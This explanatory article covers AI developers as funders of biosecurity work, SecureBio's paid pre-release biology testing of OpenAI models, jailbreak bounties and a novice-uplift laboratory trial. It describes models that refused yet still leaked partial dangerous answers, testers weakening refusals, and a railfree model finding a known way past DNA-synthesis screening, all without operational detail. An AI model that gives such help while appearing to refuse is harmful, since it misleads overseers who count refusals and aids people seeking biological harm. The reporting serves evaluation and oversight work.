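# Frontier AI Developers as Funders of Biological Risk Work

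## Who has paid for biological risk work, and how developers now pay

Biological risk work covers the research, testing, policy and technology meant to prevent, detect or limit disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Governments pay for most of it. A much smaller set of nonprofits concentrates on the worst cases, such as an engineered virus that spreads around the world before anyone notices it. Since about 2000, those nonprofits have relied on a few foundations for money. They now also get money from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers pay for tests of whether their own models could help someone cause a pandemic. They, and people who grew rich through them, have also begun to pay for defences against pandemics.

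### What the nonprofits do, and why few customers pay

Some nonprofits test AI models to try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. A model can give fluent answers about virology and still provide no uplift if a novice with a search engine would have got just as far. Testers also practise red-teaming, which means trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model or get past its safeguards (the trained refusals and the filters on inputs and outputs that stop it from giving dangerous help). The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invites both kinds of work in its *Request for Proposals* (2026). It would like to see studies of whether models can assist experts with novel pathogens, and an organisation that regularly checks whether a well-resourced group could get round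 the developers' safeguards.

Other groups watch for outbreaks. They place much of their hope in metagenomic sequencing, which reads whatever genetic material is in a wastewater sample or nasal swab. Because nobody has to choose in advance which pathogen to look for, it could detect a newly designed virus that a test for one known virus would miss.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had worked on DNA-synthesis screening by 2013. Companies sell DNA to order, and the genetic sequence of smallpox is public, so sellers need a way to notice when a customer orders pieces of it. Paula Olsiewski, a programme director at the foundation who worked on screening, described the problem in *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), notes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was then surveying the field.

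Coefficient Giving also funds groups working on physical protection. ProEquip works on stockpiles of respirators for critical infrastructure workers. Blueprint Biosecurity develops respirators, disinfectant vapours and far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light meant to disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Policy groups press governments to require DNA screening, stockpile respirators and keep biologists from doing the most dangerous research.

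Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to buy protection against biological risks. A city that paid for an early-warning system would also protect its neighbours for free, and in most years it would see no benefit itself. Olsiewski told GiveWell that businesses mostly avoid pandemic and bioterrorism drugs because they would be unprofitable, and that litigation costs help to keep many pharmaceutical companies out of vaccines. Political demand rose after the anthrax letters of 2001 and, in her account, fell as years passed without a major attack.

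Model testing is the exception because it has a natural customer, the developer whose model the tester is supposed to judge.

### Governments and foundations

Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, an early survey of the field, put US federal spending on civilian biosecurity at about $5.6 billion in 2012, using figures from researchers at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Less than 10% of that went to programmes concerned only with biosecurity. The rest went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as general disaster preparedness and scientific research. Christian Ruhl, writing for the donor-advice charity Founders Pledge, argues that most government health-security money still does not address the most extreme pandemics. He quotes a former senior US policymaker as saying, "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded". Founders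 Pledge was soliciting donations to its own fund on the same page, which is a reason to discount the argument a little, but the 2012 breakdown is consistent with it.

Federal support has since become less certain. HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026) reports, citing *Nature*, that staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases were told to remove those terms from its site. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supports work on emerging infectious diseases, which in this account also includes chemical and radiation threats. Officials had already paused the White House pandemic preparedness office in June 2025. Four employees told *Nature* that they saw the website change as a sign of changing priorities, though the change does not itself cut the budget.

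Private giving was always small by comparison. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, Inside Philanthropy's *As the COVID Fight Continues, Who’s Funding Surveillance for the Next Biological Threat?* (2021) described philanthropic support for biosecurity as scant, with a few exceptions. One was Coefficient Giving, which began this work about five years before COVID-19. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, and the grantmaker expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026.

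The terms of a gift can matter as much as its size. A restricted grant may only fund a named project, while general support may fund anything within the recipient's mission, including rent, unfashionable research or running costs during six months without other income. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, lists $4 million in general support for SecureBio in November 2024 and $3.43 million in February 2025 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio's outbreak-detection project. SecureBio also tests AI models, so the $4 million could have paid for either activity. Of ten grants that Good Ventures dates between September 2024 and March 2025, four are labelled simply as general support. They account for about $9.8 million of the roughly $23.3 million total. Writing about a neighbouring field in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*,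 Toma (2022) favours such funding, arguing that large commitments over several years leave room for new approaches that small restricted grants do not allow.

### Which donors left

Four private donors have stopped paying for this work outright.

- Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2009. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Crafting Strategies to Control Biological Weapons* (2009) records over $11.5 million in nearly a decade and describes the programme as in its closing phase early that year. The grants began in 2000 with an attempt to add inspections to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. When the United States declined to support the plan in 2001, Carnegie turned to teaching biologists how others might misuse their work.

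- Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, 2010. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent $44.1 million from 2000 to 2010. It underwrote the Center for Biosecurity in Pittsburgh, the forerunner of the Johns Hopkins centre, and an Interpol programme to train police against bioterrorism. Sloan usually works in ten-year cycles, and some money for research open to misuse continued afterwards under its synthetic biology programme.

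- MacArthur Foundation, some time between 2009 and 2013. The MacArthur Foundation lists two grants of $250,000, in 2007 and 2009, for an international forum on biosecurity standards.

- FTX Future Fund, November 2022. This was the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported about $132 million in awards within four months of its launch, of which 30 awards worth about $30 million came under "Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe". SecureBio got $1.2 million. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023).

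The evidence for these entries varies in strength. Carnegie and Sloan documented their own departures. The evidence for MacArthur's is one remark by Olsiewski, who said in a 2013 conversation that it had left, but added that she no longer followed the field closely. Coefficient Giving's survey repeats the claim, but its footnote leads back to the same conversation. This departure is separate from MacArthur's much better-known exit from nuclear work, which Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* describes and which ended that funding in 2023. MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Invests $5.3 Million to Help Reduce Dangers* (2006) announces nuclear and biological grants together, so $500,000 is a minimum for its biological funding. The FTX figure is a maximum, because it includes some awards the fund never paid and covers a category wider than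 biology.

Several other donors changed their funding without leaving the field. Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, set up a $100 million Global Threats Fund in 2009 to address five threats, including pandemics. Tax filings suggest that it spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011. Devex's *The Skoll Foundation broadens its strategy beyond social entrepreneurs* reports that the fund closed at the end of 2017. Its pandemic work continued in a separate organisation, Ending Pandemics, according to the Skoll Foundation's *Join us in the Journey to Transformation*. The foundation later committed another $100 million to COVID-19 and health systems (Skoll Foundation, 2021).

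The Rockefeller Foundation, a similar case, ran a $21 million programme for disease-surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011. In October 2021 it promised up to $150 million to a new Pandemic Prevention Institute, which it planned to make independent (Rockefeller Foundation, 2021). A year later it brought the institute back in-house. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that this was not a cost-cutting measure and that the foundation would continue to fund prevention directly (*Former Health Official Bright to Leave Pandemic Prevention Post*, 2022). Bloomberg did not report how much of the $150 million the foundation had spent.

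The Gates Foundation, which has supported some relevant work, is narrowing its priorities too. The Independent's *In the face of aid cuts, Gates Foundation narrows its priorities* reports that the foundation is winding down two programmes, one for digital banking and one for poverty in the United States, but infectious disease control remains among its main goals.

The most consequential change for nonprofits in this field may be at Coefficient Giving. In its 2026 call, it places sequencing-based detection and germicidal ultraviolet light outside its core priorities and tells applicants it is "much less likely" to fund them. A year earlier, Good Ventures had paid for SecureBio's sequencing project and a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria. This is a shift of emphasis at a donor whose total giving is growing. In the same call, Coefficient Giving still cites Blueprint Biosecurity, which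 works on far-UVC, as an example of past support. It would also still like to see advocacy for government-funded detection, though funding for advocacy would not cover a detection laboratory's sequencing machines.

Carnegie and Sloan together gave about $56 million in a decade. Coefficient Giving expects to spend well over that, adjusted for inflation, in 2026 alone, so the early departures probably did not cause a lasting shortfall in total funding. They did leave nonprofits with fewer funders to approach. Around 2013, Coefficient Giving knew of only one philanthropic funder with a programme dedicated to biosecurity, the Skoll fund. A nonprofit that disagrees with a dominant donor's priorities has little choice but to adapt to them. The list of departures is also a minimum, especially after 2022, because foundations announce new programmes but often say nothing when they end one, as MacArthur's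 case shows.

### Six ways a developer can pay

Developer funding for biological risk work takes six forms. Under a testing contract, a developer pays an outside organisation to examine its model, often before the public can use it, which is called a pre-release assessment. This is an assessed-party-pays arrangement, because the developer chooses and pays its own examiner. A pooled grant comes from a fund to which several developers contribute. A company grant comes from one developer's budget. A foundation or staff gift comes from a charity with close ties to a developer, or from founders and employees who own its shares. An equity investment buys part of a business, so it is available to start-ups but not to nonprofits. In-kind support consists of goods or services, usually free use of a model.

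The table shows the usual position for each, though individual contracts may differ. The last column separates money the recipient already has from money it hopes to get.

| Form | Who decides | What the payer gets | After an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing contract | The developer picks the tester and negotiates the scope | Information about its own model, and an outside assessment to cite | The tester keeps its fee for finished work unless the contract says otherwise; the developer can hire someone else next time |
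| Pooled grant | The fund's administrator or panel, within aims the contributors have agreed | Research that every contributor can use, and shared credit | The recipient keeps what it has received; no single contributor can normally recall it, but any of them can stop paying in |
| Company grant | Company staff | Research on a subject it chose, and goodwill | The recipient keeps what it has received; the company can decline to renew, and may be able to withhold later instalments |
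| Foundation or staff gift | The foundation's board and staff, or the individual donor | Progress on a cause, and credit that may rub off on the company | The recipient keeps the gift; the next one depends on a donor whose wealth rises and falls with the company |
| Equity investment | The company or its investment fund | Part-ownership, possibly with a board seat or inside information | The business keeps the cash; the investor can use its votes and sit out the next round |
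| In-kind support | Company staff | Users, feedback on the product, and goodwill | There is no cash to keep; the company can usually end access |

The forms overlap in practice. In 2024 the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has since pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, according to Observer (2026). The gift came from a foundation and went to a fund that makes grants to others. Any of the three kinds of grant can also be restricted or general, which changes how much control the payer has. A grant restricted to air filters does not directly fund a nonprofit's model testers, while general support may pay their salaries.

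Grantees can also lose money if their funder becomes insolvent. After FTX failed, some researchers never received what the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. Open Philanthropy invited applications from the affected grantees. No one appears to have suggested that their work caused the loss; their donor's wealth was concentrated in one company. A gift whose value depends on shares in an AI developer carries some of the same risk, even if no fraud is involved.

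This change of payer raises two questions. The first is whether developer money replaces funding for work that earlier donors have dropped or given lower priority, in similar amounts and for long enough that an organisation can rely on it to hire people. The second is whether recipients are independent enough to examine the firm that pays them, publish what they find and expect to survive the consequences. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on the other. A testing contract pays for no wastewater sequencing, however free the tester is to criticise the developer. A large foundation gift for sequencing could fill a funding gap and still give the recipient's leadership a reason to worry about what its model testers publish. One can mostly check replacement by adding up grants. Independence is harder to check because, although a harsh published report is some evidence of it, there is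 no similar record when an assessor softens a finding or never looks for it.

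## Paid testing before release: SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's next flagship model. It ran its biology tests on them, and three of its scientists questioned them for about 22 hours in total. OpenAI covered the costs. SecureBio published a report under its own name, and OpenAI published a shorter account on 23 April in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Neither account gives the fee. Readers can compare the two to check what OpenAI did with the findings it had paid for.

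### The access OpenAI gave

For SecureBio's week OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological content and left the model's trained refusals in place.

That arrangement worked well for learning how the model itself behaves but poorly for measuring what it knows, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the answer. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tested GPT-5.5, received a version with reduced refusals as well as one close to the launch model. SecureBio received two checkpoints (saved states of a model still in development) but doesn't describe either as having reduced refusals, and refusals interfered with its testing several times.

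### Scores against human experts

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment failed. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a respondent gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI repeats this figure in its system card for the later GPT-5.6. The newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0%, higher than every expert tested. Of the models SecureBio had tested before, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also outscored every expert.

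SecureBio ran three more question-and-answer tests on the same checkpoint. The last column of the table lists the models that did better on the questions they did not refuse.

| Test | What it covers | Newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, with images | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory uses | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half the test |
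| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%; GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have; 96 questions with written answers | 53.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.2%), which each refused about 16% |

The comparison with experts is a little loose. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so their scores and the model's don't always cover the same ones. One expert beat the model on World Class Bio but answered just two questions. The rankings among models have a similar weakness. Opus 4 refused more than nine-tenths of the pathogen test, so its lead there is based on the remaining questions, which may well have been easier.

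A high score is also hard to interpret, because answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than rescuing one at the bench. In *SecureBio AI*, their review of the previous year, SecureBio managers Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question and a key focus for 2026.

In two further tests, GPT-5.5 had to carry out work with software tools. The first, ABC-Bench, has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that assemble into a target sequence, getting an order past the screening that DNA sellers use, and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert and matched or exceeded GPT-5.4 on all three, though it set no records. It sometimes made basic errors, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. The second test, ABLE, breaks a protein-design project into nine steps, some of which require specialised biological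 AI models. GPT-5.5 refused so often on ABLE that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining runs.

### Refusals that still contained answers

Despite some of those refusals, the model still did at least part of the task. On the DNA-screening task, it partly or completely refused 23% of the time, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer when it did. On several ABLE steps, it declined, proposed a safer alternative, and then did enough work on the alternative to satisfy the original request. On one step, every run contained a statement of refusal, but the model still scored points.

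Anyone who measures safety by counting refusals would have recorded these runs as safe. The implications for biological risk are harder to judge. SecureBio names three ABLE steps where the model scored better than its refusals would suggest. Two of them, preparing a data file and choosing a suitable published software tool, are routine. The third is planning the whole project, where a leaked answer would be more useful. OpenAI had also switched off the filters, so SecureBio's test could not show whether they would have caught some of these answers in ordinary use.

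The three scientists who talked to the model saw something similar. All have doctorates, and together they have 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. They found that the model usually recognised dangerous lines of questioning and answered with general principles instead of practical detail. Its safer replies still occasionally contained information that could be used to cause harm. The scientists could also sometimes weaken its refusals, although they made no concerted attempt to. SecureBio thought this pattern would probably limit how much the model could help novices, but that an experienced person might still benefit, for instance by learning which parts of a project were likely to be hardest.

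The three scientists were impressed by the model's scientific work. Given a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It also misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until one of the scientists pointed it out. The model repeatedly refused two of the three scientists' requests in their own specialisms, so the people best placed to find the limits of its knowledge in those areas could not do so.

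### OpenAI's summary beside SecureBio's report

OpenAI's account of all this takes up less than a page of the system card. The table follows the findings one by one.

| SecureBio's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|
| Access from 2 to 9 April, biological filters off | Kept; the point about filters appears twice |
| At or near the top on knowledge tests, above the experts | Kept almost word for word, without individual scores |
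| Strong but less conclusive results with software tools; refusals limited the analysis | Kept |
| Relatively robust refusals in conversation | Kept, with different wording |
| Testers could sometimes weaken refusals | Left out |
| Some refusals still contained useful answers | Left out |
| Handling of risky questions "consistent with" earlier models such as GPT-5.4 | Changed to "stronger guardrails" than the previous leading OpenAI model |
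| No clear conclusion about how accurately the model would refuse once deployed | Left out |
| Strong scientific reasoning | Kept |
| A misread paper, and persistence in the error | Left out |
| No systematic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) | Kept |
| Help with sophisticated planning by experts "remains a critical biosecurity consideration" | Kept |

The change to "stronger guardrails" is the hardest to defend, because nothing in SecureBio's published report supports it. In conversation, GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint redirected questions in similar ways. SecureBio also tested both on BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that its experts have sorted into ones a model should answer and ones it should refuse. The new checkpoint refused fewer of the harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 did. SecureBio warned against reading much into that result, because GPT-5.4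 had its filters on and the new checkpoint did not. The same problem undermines a comparison in OpenAI's favour. The wording may have come from an earlier draft or from a conversation between the two teams, but neither team explains it in its account.

The omission of the finding about useful refusals may have a more innocent explanation. SecureBio's report opens with a summary, which OpenAI's version follows closely, and that summary does not mention the finding either. The finding appears only in the detailed sections, so anyone who worked from the first page would have missed it. This would not explain the omission of the warning that testers could weaken refusals, which is on the first page, among sentences that OpenAI reproduced nearly intact.

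OpenAI did include SecureBio's most uncomfortable conclusion, about expert planning, and the admission that nobody had systematically tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. Leaving out the misread paper, if anything, makes the model look more capable and so more worrying. The summary is fair about the model's skill at biology, which a developer has little reason to hide, but it is more favorable than SecureBio's assessment about how well the model withholds dangerous help.

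Readers can see the difference only because SecureBio published separately, which it did while the OpenAI Foundation was still considering a large grant to SecureBio's outbreak-detection team. In a later statement of its practices, SecureBio says it issues its own reports to stop companies' accounts from taking its findings out of context.

### What a week allows

A week was long enough because SecureBio had already written its questions and collected the experts' scores, so the remaining work was mostly computing. It ran the knowledge tests at least ten times and the ABLE steps at least twenty times, which is why the margins of error on its scores are small (0.3 percentage points for the virology test).

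Human testing is slower, and three scientists shared twenty-two hours, about seven each, to cover two checkpoints and fields from virus evolution to gut bacteria. They could notice that refusals sometimes gave away information, but they could hardly find out how often this happened across biology, or whether a determined person could rely on it. Systematic jailbreak testing is open-ended, and a week leaves little room for it alongside everything else, though SecureBio does not blame the deadline for its absence. A week was also too short to recruit volunteers and watch them work with the model in a laboratory.

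The model was also still changing. OpenAI notes that the checkpoints differed slightly from the model it released, and that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. The differences may not be negligible. The newer checkpoint scored 53.2% on World Class Bio in SecureBio's April report, while GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% on the same test in OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's next assessment. That gap is larger than the one between the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.4. The released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have changed the software around the model or how it counted refusals.

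OpenAI published the system card two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. That is probably enough time to adjust a filter, but not much to retrain a model and have outsiders check it again. OpenAI's summary does not mention any change made in response to SecureBio's findings.

It is unclear how much an outside result could have changed in any case. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI names external testing as one of its sources of evidence, but it judges how dangerous a model is by comparing scores on a separate list of evaluations with thresholds it has chosen. The list includes SecureBio's virology test, which OpenAI runs itself. The threshold for that test is 31%, roughly the level that the best fifth of the experts reached. Models have been well past it for some time, so OpenAI already treats them as "High" capability, meaning they might give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat.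 An assessor who finds that a model is very good at virology therefore confirms something OpenAI already assumes. A finding about safeguards would be more valuable, but the week in April covered safeguards least well.

### How the terms changed with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI gave SecureBio's testers access again within months, though no funding terms are public for the later rounds. It released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the testers had a "railfree" variant as well as the launch candidate. A railfree model has neither filters nor trained refusals, so it removes the main obstacle testers faced in the April assessment.

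The launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task. The railfree variant set a record on it and, in most attempts, found a known method that defeats one commercial screening algorithm, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. SecureBio could therefore report separately that the model had the ability and that its training suppressed it, whereas its single result in April had mixed refusal with ability.

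OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every earlier model on three of the four knowledge tests and reached 68% on World Class Bio.

OpenAI's second summary does not repeat the slant of the first, at least on capability. It gives individual scores this time and reports SecureBio's view that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors". SecureBio's own public summary had used the milder phrase "meaningful expert uplift". However, OpenAI's section on SecureBio's capability tests leaves out the observation that, without filters, the model occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its replies.

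SecureBio got its least favourable result when it ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts, so it rarely blocked ordinary biology. SecureBio ran the test after the limited release, so the result could not inform the decision to give the first organisations access.

SecureBio's access had widened again by the time OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. SecureBio received a pre-release version, a railfree version and two versions with safeguards in place. Astra set a new high of 57.8% on the virology test but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). The two railfree models scored almost the same on the DNA-screening task. Astra produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both of the task's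 criteria, although SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the answer would work in practice. OpenAI lists refusal behaviour among the things SecureBio examined, but the card's section on the testing reports only capability results.

The same card shows how much a score depends on who calculates it. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run of the virology test, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, which OpenAI does to set an upper limit on what the model might know. SecureBio's 57.8% leaves out refused questions. All three scores are reasonable, but which one a reader sees could affect their idea of how fast models are improving.

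Access to the models has improved since April, but it is unknown whether the testers now get more time or money, because SecureBio's public summary of the GPT-5.6 work gives neither the dates of access nor a fee. SecureBio says in its statement of practices that it asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and never accepts a fee that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

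Other testers accept tighter terms from OpenAI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work autonomously, examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, though its test was not biological. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. This gave OpenAI much more control than a right to point out trade secrets would. METR disclosed the approval requirement at the top of the post.

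### Who else sells biological testing, and who buys

Pre-release assessments are only part of SecureBio's business. Mueller and Donoughe, its executive director and its director of AI, list other services it supplied to developers in 2025. It licensed its tests to more than one company, collected experts' scores for comparison, and checked the quality of other tests. It also supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which several developers used to decide what to filter out of their models' training data. Mueller and Donoughe do not name those developers or give any prices.

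The filtering work creates a conflict of interest that has little to do with who pays. If SecureBio helps a developer remove dangerous knowledge from a model and later tests that model, it is partly assessing its own work. The licences raise a milder concern. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, so it has more salaries to pay and more reason to want its customers to come back. But it also has income from sources other than developers, including a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a research contract with CAISI and a share of a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

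Other suppliers mostly help developers build tests that the developers run themselves. The consultancy Deloitte and Signature Science worked with SecureBio on long virology tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial digest of that model's system card. Gryphon Scientific helped OpenAI write 60 questions about unwritten laboratory know-how. For Astra, OpenAI used a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, and unpublished measurements from Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory assays for drug discovery. Academic researchers supplied more unpublished data. OpenAI does not disclose whether or how much it paid them.

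A company that supplies a test has much less say in an assessment than one that carries it out, because it does not choose the settings, see the model's answers or write the report. Far fewer organisations carry out assessments than supply tests. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, names LatchBio as an outside evaluator whose work complements its internal tests before and after release. Mueller and Donoughe list Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as developers that have cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents. A citation does not show that Google has hired an outside evaluator, since a developer can run a licensed or published test with its own staff.

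When GPT-5.6 came out, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described independent confirmation of OpenAI's claims as scarce. METR's evaluation had been inconclusive, and SecureBio's results were the only independent ones available. Developers can choose their testers, but there are few in biology, which gives an established nonprofit some bargaining power. If one tester lost access, the public could also be left with no outside results.

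Bounties are the only part of this market with published prices. OpenAI offers a cash prize for finding a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed biological safety list. In 2025 it ran such contests for ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. Each had ten questions, with $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 and cut the list to five questions. It opened on 23 April, the day OpenAI published the model's system card, and took applications until 22 June. In July OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

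SecureBio gets its costs whatever it finds, but a bounty hunter is paid only for showing that the safeguards fail. Bounty hunters therefore have a strong reason to report failures and little reason to flatter OpenAI. But an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety unless OpenAI also reveals how many capable people tried and for how long. Entrants to the GPT-5.5 contest had to get their answers without setting off OpenAI's moderation, so the contest tested the defences a real user would meet, which SecureBio's April assessment could not. However, it did so only after the model was on sale, and only in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

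Government institutes can test models without a developer's fee. CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in such capabilities over a version of the older GPT-5 with its refusals removed. OpenAI's card reports this in two short paragraphs without scores, so the public learned far more from SecureBio, which OpenAI paid, than from the card's account of the government's work. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI lists it under outside tests of cyber capabilities, not biological ones.

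## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 did not show whether a beginner with the model would get further in a laboratory than a beginner with a search engine. Only one large public trial has tested this kind of help with laboratory work. It used models from 2025, and an industry body of AI developers paid for part of it.

### What a trial adds to a benchmark

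Experts write the questions for benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using technical language and including the details needed for a good answer. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the steps in a good one by hand.

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. With enough people, talent and experience are spread fairly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. The group without a model shows how far people get with the internet alone, which is the baseline for measuring uplift.

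AI models can help novices with biology tasks done entirely on a computer, but novices using them can still score well below the models alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose about three and a half times. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 22% for experts and 55% to 61% for the latest models with no human involved. The novices may have scored lower than the latest models partly because they used older ones, but they probably also failed to get everything they could out of the models.

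Trials are slow and expensive. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million in a post for METR (2026), where he works. Setting up a benchmark can cost less or more than that. He estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But a trial is much harder to repeat when a new model comes out. SecureBio can rerun its questions within days, whereas a trial needs new novices and another two months in the laboratory. Righetti's team of four spent over a year on theirs, and developers released four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran. He reasonably adds that benchmarks don't stay useful for long either, because models now beat most new ones within months.

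### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. Most of the research team works at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

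The tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers, assemble two small loops of DNA without errors, and get cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. They also had a warm-up task in measuring liquids and an extra task in measuring RNA.

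Staff told participants what to achieve but left them to find their own methods. Participants picked materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its primary outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. They counted dropouts as failures.

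Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
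| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### Four people against five

The percentages in the last row represent four successes in the AI group and five in the internet group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the result a tie. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

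From pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, or roughly 14 people against 31. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. This chance, called statistical power, fell sharply when hardly anyone finished.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded with the internet alone, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would mean nine or ten finishers in the AI group against five in the internet group, and a tripling would mean about 13. Thirteen is also the smallest number that would have been statistically significant under the trial's own test. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of novices who finished.

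A trial with a 90% chance of detecting that doubling would need roughly 450 people in each group. Active Site's *Summer Humanities Fellow*, a job advertisement for a similar study in 2026, offers $26.25 an hour. At that rate, 156 hours would cost about $4,100 per person before bonuses, so wages for 900 people would be about $3.7 million, almost twice the total cost of the first trial.

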